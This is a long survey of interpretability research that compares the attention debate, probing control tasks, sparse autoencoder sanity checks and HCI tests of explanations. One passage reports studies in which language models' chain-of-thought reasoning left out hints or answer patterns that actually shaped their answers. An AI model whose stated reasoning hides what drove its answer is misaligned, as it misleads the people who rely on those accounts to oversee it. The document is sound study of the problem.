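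Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, left the network alone and scrambled the probe's task. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which depend on context: "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a morning run". For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the difference between the two scores:

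selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, which used arbitrary tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. Because the more flexible probe was far better at memorising arbitrary tags, its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo.

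Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between trained and untrained networks. The untrained network kept ELMo's representations of individual words but passed them through a random layer instead of ELMo's trained layers.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | One-hidden-layer probe: accuracy | One-hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
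| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes for parts of speech are about as accurate on the untrained layer as on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone suggests that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But probes on the second layer are more selective, which suggests that they rely less on recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang also found that shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

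Later researchers questioned the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits are needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as how often the probe is right, and researchers do not have to tune the probe for selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task, seems misleading. Its method, which reads properties by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from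 the probe. Each control label depends only on the word, so activations that identify words clearly make the control task easier.

Control tasks therefore work best when researchers choose the random labels to match a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will restore the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The separation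 is clearer in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where the real probes scored almost 100% on one task with two possible answers, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Because a sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model describe them. The language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. Researchers then give it passages with some words marked, and it judges whether the marks fit the description. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the feature's *auto-interpretability* score.

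Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each normal model and on several random versions. One version had the model's parameters from before training. In others, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the input for a given word was different each time it appeared.

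In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The smallest model showed a clearer gap. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations also often did not distinguish the trained version from the random one.

The features differed more than their scores. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few words or word fragments, whereas features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. One feature from a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. One feature from a trained model responded to phrases about economic development.

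A high average score cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, because the score may only reflect that particular words recur in text and that even a random network keeps them distinguishable. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they admit that an autoencoder may correctly describe a random network's simple computation.

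Other results limit the finding. Bricken and colleagues had compared a trained one-layer model with a random one in 2023, and their scores distinguished the two. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones. In the online argument that followed Heap's paper, Samuel Marks wrote that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times" (cited in Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, 2026). By 2025 the mechanistic community evidently had its own disputes about who had done what first.

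A year later, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. Another did the same to the encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but only within a set distance of their random starting points. On Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

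In the version whose directions could move, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet this limit with 0.8 units of its random start and 0.6 units of a learned component perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Some of that version's success may therefore come from learning. Even so, if an autoencoder can score almost as well under this restriction, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that its directions match the model's own concepts.

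### Who knew about the earlier tests?

Hewitt and Liang do not cite Adebayo's paper, which had come out eleven months earlier. They may have read it anyway, but they had little need of it because NLP researchers were already probing random networks, and Zhang and Bowman's paper had appeared a month before Adebayo's. Adebayo and colleagues say their second test was inspired by a 2017 paper in which Chiyuan Zhang and others showed that neural networks can memorise completely random labels. Hewitt and Liang cite the same paper and explain how their control tasks differ from it. The two checks seem to have developed independently from this shared source.

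The third check comes from a paper by Heap and colleagues, whose first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, did not cite Adebayo. The revised version does, and presents the experiment as the same kind of sanity check. Their papers suggest that they reached the idea through work on sparse autoencoders and connected it to saliency maps afterwards, though they may have known about Adebayo's test from the start.

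Neither version of Heap and colleagues' paper cites Hewitt and Liang or the earlier probing work on untrained networks, and they seem to have missed a relevant result. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that word identity is especially easy to recover from an untrained network, which could explain why Heap's random models produced so many features for single words. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to explore whether random networks preserve or create sparse structure, and left the cause to future work. They would still have needed their experiment, since a probe and an auto-interpretability score can fail in different ways, but the older result would have given them a more specific hypothesis to test.

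Terminology probably played only a small part. "Control task" and "selectivity" are unfamiliar outside probing, but papers in all three communities describe networks as "random" or "untrained", which are easy to search for. A researcher looking for problems with sparse autoencoders had less reason to open a paper about part-of-speech tags in ELMo. By 2026 the checks were better known. Lan and colleagues list missing sanity checks as a common fault of mechanistic studies and cite Adebayo. Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their survey of mechanistic interpretability.

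### When two explanations disagree

Comparison with a random model can show that an explanation doesn't depend on what the trained model has learned. This comparison is less useful when two explanations depend on the trained model but contradict each other, which has happened in both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability.

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the *disagreement problem*, in which attribution methods give different explanations for the same prediction. They interviewed data scientists about what they would count as a disagreement, turned the answers into measures, and compared six popular methods on four datasets. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top features that two methods have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the top features that both methods rank in the same position.

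Suppose LIME ranks the debt ratio first and late payments second for the refused loan, while integrated gradients reverses the order. The feature agreement for the top two is 2/2 = 1, but the rank agreement is 0/2 = 0. The applicant would hear about the same two problems from either method but get different advice about which to fix first. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners mostly used ad hoc rules to choose between them. Tessa Han also worked on this study, and her results on neighbourhoods explain how two conflicting rankings can both be correct.

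The mechanistic dispute concerned a small network that learned to combine shuffles of five cards. The network receives two shuffles and outputs the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and combining any two gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a *group* and call combining two of its members multiplication.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in 2023 that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, a table of numbers, and multiply the matrices. This works because the matrices combine in the same way as the shuffles. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the networks instead sort shuffles into classes called *cosets*. For example, sorting them by where the first card ends up gives five classes of 24 shuffles each. The network can find the answer's class under several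 different sortings, until only one shuffle fits them all.

The accounts are hard to tell apart because the matrices and the classes are mathematically related. Each shuffle moves the five classes around in a way that a matrix can describe, so activations that record class membership will also partly match the matrix account. Lan and colleagues describe both accounts as partially correct but say they can't be compared directly because the experiments differed. Both teams studied the network's internals closely and published peer-reviewed papers at ICML, and Stander and colleagues explicitly compared their account with Chughtai's, so separate venues or unfamiliar terms can't explain the dispute.

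Wilson Wu and colleagues later partly reconciled the two accounts and tested their own explanation by using it to prove how accurate the network must be at minimum. Checking every pair of shuffles takes 120 × 120 = 14,400 runs of the network. An explanation that captures the network's real structure should make it possible to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time exhaustive checking took, but for fewer than half of the networks they trained. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

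Krishna's measures could not have settled the group-multiplication dispute because they compare two rankings of the same features. In both mechanistic accounts, the network needs both shuffles. The accounts could even match on which neurons matter most and still differ on what those neurons compute. A proof like Wu's would not show the loan applicant which ranking to follow, because it tests whether an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy over all inputs, while LIME only describes how the model behaves near one application. Activation patching might show where the network handles her debt ratio, but both rankings could still be right. The word "explanation" means different things in the two disputes, and translating the technical terms would not have given the researchers a test that worked for both.

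### Attempts at common tests

MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, is the most direct attempt to standardise tests of mechanistic methods. It uses four tasks and five models. One part ranks methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other tests whether a method can locate an intermediate quantity, which researchers specify in advance, in the model's activations. Attribution methods and learned masks did best in the first part. In the second, a supervised method related to interchange interventions did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

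MIB connects the NLP and mechanistic communities. Researchers from both wrote it, including Belinkov, Geiger and Wiegreffe from NLP interpretability and Arcuschin Moreno, who co-organised the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop. BlackboxNLP used MIB for a shared task in 2025, in which teams compete on the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues also combined tests from both communities. They took their probing test from SAEBench, which mechanistic researchers built for sparse autoencoders, and their editing test from RAVEL, which Geiger and Christopher Potts co-wrote with others.

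MIB is much less useful for explainable AI. Researchers who study input attribution have a separate benchmark, OpenXAI, which measures properties such as faithfulness and stability. A method for ranking an applicant's debts and late payments doesn't obviously fit in MIB, nor does a method for finding circuits in OpenXAI. MIB alone would not have settled the group-multiplication dispute either, because its second part requires agreement on the quantities a model should compute, and the two teams disagreed about those quantities.

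In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers of evidence, called TRUST, for any interpretation method. The first tier requires that the model predicts well and that the interpretation is accurate and useful for its purpose. Higher tiers require review by independent experts, stable results that different professions understand in the same way, and tests on dozens of tasks. To reach the top tier, an interpretation must lead to a discovery that a new experiment confirms. They also warn of "jargon collision", as when a statistician uses "bias" to mean a systematic error and a regulator takes it to mean discrimination.

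TRUST also allows for random controls. In a heart-disease study that Sanchez and Yu use as an example, biologists reviewed gene interactions that a method had found, mixed with random and middling candidates, without knowing which were which. This checks whether experts will find a plausible explanation for any candidate, even a random one. But the main example, a method called iterative random forests, also inspired the framework, so its good result is weak evidence that the tiers suit other methods. Testing on dozens of tasks may also be too expensive for a small team with a new idea.

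Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions for judging mechanistic claims. It covers only those claims, although the team includes several NLP researchers and Stella Biderman, who co-wrote a paper on the coset side of the group-multiplication dispute.

Lan and colleagues propose *continuous reviewing*, in which researchers would post replications, failed experiments and objections on a shared platform after a paper is published and link them to the specific claims they affect. Their example is a forum comment about the circuit for the John-and-Mary task. A researcher had tested the published circuit differently and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, a result that someone reading only the paper would miss. Recurring lessons would become guidelines on the platform, such as running a method on a random model before trusting its results. The platform would serve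 mechanistic researchers, however, and it is still only a proposal, with users yet to be recruited.

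## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

In 2019, NLP researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Both sides published at ACL conferences, used the same datasets and code, and thanked each other in their papers, so they were in contact. Much of the argument was about what "explanation" means, and the dispute helped establish the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

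### Attention weights in a four-word review

Most of the models in the dispute were classifiers built on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers for each word. The model then gives each word a weight, as an attention head does, and makes its prediction from the weighted total of these lists. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose such a model reads "The film was dull" and gives the four words weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. A heatmap of the weights would highlight "dull", which looks like a good explanation for a negative verdict. For simplicity, suppose also that each word has only one number, with negative numbers counting against the film. If the numbers are 0, 0, 0 and −4, the weighted total is −2.8, which the logistic formula converts to a 6% probability that the review is positive. Swapping the weights of "was" and "dull"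 changes the total to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so the prediction depends on the weights.

But a recurrent network carries information from word to word, so the numbers for "was" may already reflect "dull". If the four numbers are −2.5, −3, −3 and −3.5, the total is −3.3 and the probability is 4%. The same swap now changes the total to −3.0 and the probability to 5%. The heatmap would highlight "was" instead of "dull", but the prediction would hardly change.

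### Moving and removing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of real models for text classification, question answering and entailment. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

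For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the IMDb average rose to about 0.65.

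The second test in "Attention is not Explanation" was whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace left the rest of the trained model alone and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, but the median change in the model's output after shuffling was only 0.006. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead. It succeeded for many texts in most datasets. The main exception was a set of hospital records used to predict diabetes, where a few words gave strong evidence and moving the weights away from them did change the prediction.

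In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose a different class. The models classified questions by topic and reviews by star rating. In recurrent models that assigned weights to whole sentences, setting the highest weight to zero changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

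Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. They concluded that attention predicts importance, but noisily, which is a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title.

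### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights for three reasons. First, a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that a researcher inserts afterwards may be ones the model would never produce. Second, finding alternative weights was too easy. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to a single number, and many sets of weights will give the same number if one can choose a new set for every review. Third, a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had already conceded some of this, including that a text may have several plausible explanations.

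Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first gave every word the same weight to see whether the model needed attention. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped both news datasets as unsuitable. They then trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less surprising.

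For the third test, they trained complete models to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights could not differ from the original's as much as they did in Jain and Wallace's search. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that learned them. They gave fixed weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation, then measured its F1 score.

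| Weights used by the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain real information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse, except on the anaemia data, where they had stayed closer to the originals.

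These results partly supported both sides. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, a faithful one or both. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a rival explanation does not refute it, and testing it would mean asking people whether they find it plausible, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If it has to be faithful, identifying the words that led to the prediction, alternative weights are a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weaker definition partly from Rudin, who had described explanations that way to argue against relying on them. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warned against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to test attention on their own tasks.

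### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction the basis for evaluating explanations in general. They defined *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They credited the distinction to a 2017 paper by Bernease Herman and to Wiegreffe and Pinter. They found that other authors called faithfulness, or something close to it, "fidelity", "accountability", "descriptive accuracy", "transparency" and "robustness", and that plausibility was also called "persuasiveness".

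Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of a judge misled about a reoffending score. They also imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though no explanation described the model's reasoning. They therefore advised against using people's ratings or performance to measure faithfulness. They also wanted researchers to test models that are supposedly interpretable by design, as many had thought attention models were.

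Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the attention dispute to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test rests on the assumption that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is similar too, so its explanations should also match. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg did not necessarily endorse these assumptions, and the second is doubtful because models can reach the same predictions by different methods. A model trained to attend to different words may have learned a different method, in which case its attention weights and the original's could both be faithful.

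Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation simpler than the model to fail on some input, so one more counterexample would prove little. They called for graded measures that could show when a method is faithful enough to use.

### Scoring the two separately

By then researchers had begun to score the two properties separately. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, whose team also included Wallace, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Agreement with the marked passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the team used two differences in the probability the model gives to its prediction:

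comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is negative. Its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, which means the words mattered, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05, which means they were nearly enough by themselves. A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

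On film reviews, attention agreed best with people, scoring 0.417, compared with 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME. The order was reversed for comprehensiveness, where LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven datasets but the best agreement with people on five. Neither "attention is explanation" nor "attention is not explanation" summarizes these results well.

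The measures have a weakness that also affects activation patching with random noise. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Most papers in the debate aimed to tell developers which input words mattered, and Bastings and Filippova also wondered why anyone needed attention for this when saliency methods exist to do it. Attention weights show what one layer reads after earlier layers have mixed the words together, whereas a gradient follows the whole computation back to the input.

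### "Faithful" after the attention debate

From 2023 researchers applied the term "faithful" to *chain-of-thought reasoning*, the text a language model writes before its answer. This text often reads like a plausible explanation, and they tested whether it was also faithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, and their arguments for it almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

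Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a different test in 2023. They cut the model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it did not, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. The test resembles the ERASER measures, except that it removes part of the explanation instead of part of the input.

Lanham's, Turpin's and Chen's teams all used "faithful" roughly as Jacovi and Goldberg had, but their tests can give different results. Suppose a hint leads a model to write a false argument that never mentions the hint, and the model then bases its answer on that argument. The reasoning passes Lanham's test because cutting out the argument would change the answer. It fails Turpin's and Chen's tests because it leaves out the hint. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank objected in 2023 that many such tests only compare a model's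 outputs with each other, so they measure self-consistency and do not show whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

Mechanistic researchers use "faithful" in yet another way. Saphra and Wiegreffe write of circuits that "faithfully" replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task. Jacovi and Goldberg called this kind of match between outputs "fidelity" and treated it as one way of testing faithfulness. The general definition of faithfulness has thus stayed fairly stable since 2020, but researchers test heatmaps, arguments and circuits for it in different ways, so the scores are not comparable.

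### How much did shared venues help?

Jain and Wallace's paper appeared in February 2019, followed quickly by Serrano and Smith's in June and Wiegreffe and Pinter's in August. Wiegreffe and Pinter had first published their theoretical objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response. Jain and Wallace also released their code and data, so Wiegreffe and Pinter could reproduce the original scores before changing the experiment. They left out one dataset because some of its tweets were no longer available.

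The authors had a shared audience and a reason to answer each other because they published at the same conferences. But the fastest reply came through a blog, and sharing code probably saved more time than sharing a venue. The reviewers were anonymous, so their influence is hard to judge. Researchers in the same community still duplicated work, and Serrano and Smith describe Jain and Wallace's study as independent and simultaneous. The overlap was useful because two different experiments pointed to the same problem with recurrent networks.

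Researchers in the later debate engaged less with each other's work. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, found that contributors from different areas often did not cite each other, and that even those in the same area sometimes did not. Most researchers tested one or two tasks of their own choice and used different models, so their results were hard to compare. Results depend heavily on the task. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the attention weights did little harm when a model classified a single text but seriously damaged translation, where the model relies on attention much more.

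Even a point on which both sides had agreed came into doubt. In 2021 Michael Neely and colleagues compared attention with several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them. A low correlation between attention and gradients may therefore reveal little about attention in particular. Researchers still lacked an accepted way to measure faithfulness, and a plausible explanation did not necessarily help people. Akula and Zhu chose tasks on which attention matched feature importance for *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), and concluded from experiments with people that attention still could not serve as an explanation.

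Researchers still study attention, often more cautiously. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic papers still present attention patterns as maps of important inputs but more often confirm them with causal experiments. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In difficult cases, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so attention did not distinguish failures from successes. The paper warns that attention weights show where a model routes information but not whether the model uses that information.

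## Human-computer interaction and the testing of explanations on people

HCI researchers had been testing explanations on people for years before the attention debate, mostly under the name "intelligibility". They cared more about whether an explanation helped people understand the system or make better decisions than about whether it convinced them.

### Intelligibility before explainable AI

In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards wrote about *context-aware* systems, such as one that forwards a person's calls to whichever office they have walked into. They doubted that designers could program the right action for every situation, because the right action may depend on moods, relationships and intentions that no sensor can detect. They argued that such systems should be intelligible, give feedback, disclose who is doing what and leave users in control. One of their examples was a system at Apple that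 played a sound whenever someone else opened a user's shared folders. The users had agreed to share the folders, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers opened them.

Their essay reported no experiment, but other HCI researchers tested how well people understood such systems. By 2007 they had found that people who used an intelligent system got better at telling what it was sensing, but tended to keep their mistaken ideas about how it worked.

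In 2009 Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared several kinds of explanation in experiments with more than 200 participants. They showed participants examples from a system that judged from body temperature, heart rate and pace whether someone was exercising. Some participants received no explanation. Others learned why the system had given its answer, why it had not given the other answer, how to get a particular answer, or what it would do if the inputs changed. All then took a test on how the system worked. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. People given "why not" explanations understood the system less well than those given "why" explanations, but still performed adequately.

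HCI researchers later built explanations into working software, and by 2011 they had designed a phone application that answered eight types of question about its own behaviour. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) described a system that explained to users how it had made each prediction and let them explain their corrections to it. This two-way explanation raised participants' understanding of the system by 52%.

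In interviews with 21 users of everyday intelligent software, *Are Explanations Always Important?* found that people do not always want explanations. The users often expected an explanation to take more effort than it was worth, and they could sometimes understand a system without one.

### Miller's argument

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) accused AI researchers of building explanations for themselves. They adapted this criticism from Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers who design for people like themselves. They argued that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't understand it.

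Miller's team reviewed the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Members of the community had suggested the papers, and Miller's team had contributed none. The team set aside one survey of psychology and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Four of the 17 cited suitable research on how people explain things, and a fifth both cited and built on it. Fourteen presented something that researchers could test on people, and four of those, including the papers on LIME and Kulesza's system, reported such a test.

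Miller and colleagues called this a light scan and did not claim that it was comprehensive. Their criteria counted citations of social science but probably not of HCI research on particular systems. Although they complained that AI researchers had overlooked social science, they made little use of HCI research, which was closer to AI. Their paper cites neither Bellotti and Edwards nor Lim's experiments.

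In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to show what AI researchers were missing. He concluded that explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose someone asks why Mr Jones opened a window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if the person wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, a loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her when it accepted her sister needs to hear how the two applications differ. Given only a list of coefficients, she would have to work that out herself. Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause of the decision.

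Miller also found that explanations are *selected*, meaning that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and pick out one or two, often something abnormal or something a person could have controlled. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people preferred simple explanations even when a complicated one was more likely to be true. This preference conflicts with faithfulness. If the bank's network used all four inputs, an explanation that mentions only the applicant's debt may satisfy her because it leaves out most of the calculation.

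Miller's other two main findings were that causes make better explanations than probabilities, and that explaining is a social act in which a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

Miller's sources mostly studied people explaining events to each other, so AI researchers still had to test whether the findings carry over to machines. Lim's results are a complication because "why not" explanations did worse than "why" explanations, even though they are more openly contrastive. But Lim's system had only two possible answers, so explaining why it chose one already partly explained why it did not choose the other. The participants were also trying to learn how the whole system worked, whereas Miller was mainly interested in people who want to understand one surprising event.

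*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits the idea of contrast with inspiring many researchers to work on *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, such as "the bank would have accepted you with a debt ratio of 30%". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested explanations on people working with a computer agent and found that counterfactuals helped and confidence scores had shortcomings. That fits Miller's view of probabilities, since a confidence score gives no cause.

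### When a faithful explanation does not help

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness and fail an HCI test, or the reverse, because researchers who measure faithfulness compare the explanation with the model, whereas HCI researchers compare people who received the explanation with people who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people the model's own formula, an explanation that was faithful by design. Over four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. In the first, 1,250 people priced apartments in New York. Four groups had a model. Two of them had one with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other two had one with eight. For each model, one group saw the formula and the other saw only the predictions. A fifth group had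 no model. The two models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the first four groups came from how the researchers presented the models.

Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. For example, a participant might guess that the model will predict $1.2 million, see that it predicts $1.4 million, and then estimate $1.3 million for an apartment that sold for $1.1 million. Her *simulation error*, the gap between her guess and the model's prediction, is $0.2 million. Her *deviation*, the gap between her estimate and the model's prediction, is $0.1 million. Her *prediction error*, the gap between her estimate and the sale price, is $0.2 million.

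People who saw the two-input formula had the lowest simulation error, so the formula helped them understand the model. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. Departing from the model's predictions made them less accurate, because the model predicted better than its users on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment in the test was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms, designed to make the model overestimate its price. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who saw the model's formula could read the $350,000 figure on their screens, but they corrected the overestimate less than participants who saw no formula. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average gave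 the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the difference between the groups. The harm therefore came partly from how the screen presented the formula, which a designer can change without changing the model or the explanation. A faithfulness score would not have detected this harm, because it would have been perfect in every experiment.

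These participants were members of the public, who might be expected to struggle with a regression formula. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted common problems in an income dataset and watched 11 data scientists explore it. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can see the whole model in a set of plots. The other five used SHAP, which gives each input a score based on Shapley values.

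One planted problem concerned missing ages. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the real age with 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One of the others said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

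Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Only 18.3% of all respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for models that people can read directly.

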